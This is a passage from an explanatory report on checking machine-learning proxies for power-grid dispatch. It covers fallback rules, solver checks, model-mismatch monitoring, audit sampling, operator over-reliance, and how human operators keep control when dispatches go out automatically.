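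If the solver is late or finds no answer, the operator needs a simpler rule. Suppose the two-bus grid is running at 95 and 55 MW and demand rises to 160 MW. Raising generator B by 10 MW meets the demand without adding to the flow on the line. The resulting dispatch costs $5,150 an hour, 3% more than the minimum, and requires no optimization. On a large grid, such a rule would need its own check against the line limits.

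A solver that uses the same wrong line limit as the proxy will return a dispatch with the same fault. The backup therefore helps with bad predictions but not with errors in the model. Ammann's monitor checks whether incoming measurements still agree with the model. If they don't, the operator can lower the doubtful limits before trusting either the proxy or the solver.

The fallback solver also needs regular use. At a tolerance of 1%, the hybrid solver hardly ever needed it on that batch, so a fault in the connection to it could go unnoticed for a long time. The operator could also send it a random sample of accepted cases. Sampling one case in a thousand would add about 0.7 seconds to the batch and lower the speedup from 925 to about 480. Saving the inputs and dual variables of each accepted case would let an auditor repeat the check later.

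People also need practice in questioning AI outputs. Think Digital Partners' *National Grid turns to AI to tackle cyber risk and regulatory complexity* (2026) describes AI tools that track regulations for National Grid, a British network company. The company sees a risk that employees will stop questioning the tools' output, and it trains staff at all levels in the tools' limits. The same could happen in a control room where nearly every dispatch arrives with a valid certificate. Operators who rarely see a rejection may be slow to handle one, while frequent false alarms may tempt operators to loosen the tolerance.

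Sending accepted dispatches straight to the power plants would leave even less time for human judgement. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on AI safety, warns that a trivial loop is enough to turn an AI tool into an agent that acts by itself. When a proxy only advises an operator, there is time for a person to deal with a failed check. If dispatches are sent automatically, the backup also has to start automatically, and the operator needs a way to take control when the measurements no longer fit the model.
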